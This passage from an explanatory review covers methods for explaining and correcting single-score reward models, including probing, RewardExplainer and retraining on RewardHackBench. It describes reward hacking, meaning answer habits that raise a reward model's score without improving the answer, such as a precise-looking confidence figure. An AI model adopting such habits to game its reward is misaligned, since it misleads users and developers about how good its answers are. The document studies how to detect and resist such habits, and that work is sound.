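Developers with a single-score model can look for explanations of its scores after training, for example by regressing them on named features. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that HelpSteer2's five human ratings explained 31–42% of the variation in their six models' scores for answers to the same prompt. Noise in the ratings must account for some of the rest, but the models may also respond to qualities that the ratings don't cover.

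Another way is probing, in which researchers freeze a model and train small predictors on its internal state. ArmoRM and ProbeRM both produced their criterion scores this way, from the frozen body of a single-score model, so the same technique can build criteria into a reward or explain an existing score afterwards. The two uses differ in which score trains the policy. ProbeRM uses the average of its five probes, so each has a one-fifth weight in the reward. If developers kept the original score, the probes would show what information the model contains, but not which information it uses. In the smaller ProbeRM model, the original score averaged 61% across four benchmarks and the average of the probes 66%, so the two scores clearly differed.

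A language model can also write the explanation. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one to name the behaviours, such as breaking a process into steps, that made a reward model prefer one answer to another. A second language model then tests the explanation by adding the behaviour to the losing answer and removing it from the winning one. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the reward model's score and removing it lowers the score.

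Across three reward models, 38–48% of the trained model's explanations passed, compared with 35–38% of GPT-4o's and 19–23% of those from an older method with a fixed list of attributes. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, 25% would pass. More than half of the trained model's explanations failed, although a clumsy edit can make a correct explanation fail.

ProbeRM's built-in criteria did better on a similar test, where the matching output fell after 88–100% of the damaging edits. But that test was easier because it only removed qualities, human reviewers had corrected the edits, and an output could pass by reacting to any kind of damage. He and colleagues set a harder task, requiring their explanations to identify the cause of a particular preference without a list to choose from. Neither paper tests both kinds of explanation on the same answers, so the results don't establish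 which is more faithful.

Later explanations can reveal faults for which nobody created a criterion. He and colleagues used 50 pairs of answers to identify six habits that could raise a score without improving the answer. One was adding a precise-looking confidence figure to a prediction. A reward split into correctness and verbosity has no output that would show this habit.

They then retrained each reward model on pairs in which the worse answer had one of these habits. For comparison, they retrained it on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows scores on RewardHackBench, a test of whether reward models resist such tricks.

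| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data alone produced at least 60% of each gain, and the explanations added 0.4 to 3.1 points. On a second test of bias, the explanations added 5.3 and 4.4 points for the first two models and 0.3 for the third. People can therefore address a single-score model's faults without splitting the reward, though the benefit was small for the model that was already the most resistant to bias.

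Developers can also correct a reward model by editing its internal representation of a named attribute. *BiasReducer* (2026) reports that the most useful edits varied between datasets and between reward models, and that one fixed edit worked less well than edits chosen for each dataset. A developer who replaces the reward model or moves to a new kind of prompt would have to look for the faults again.
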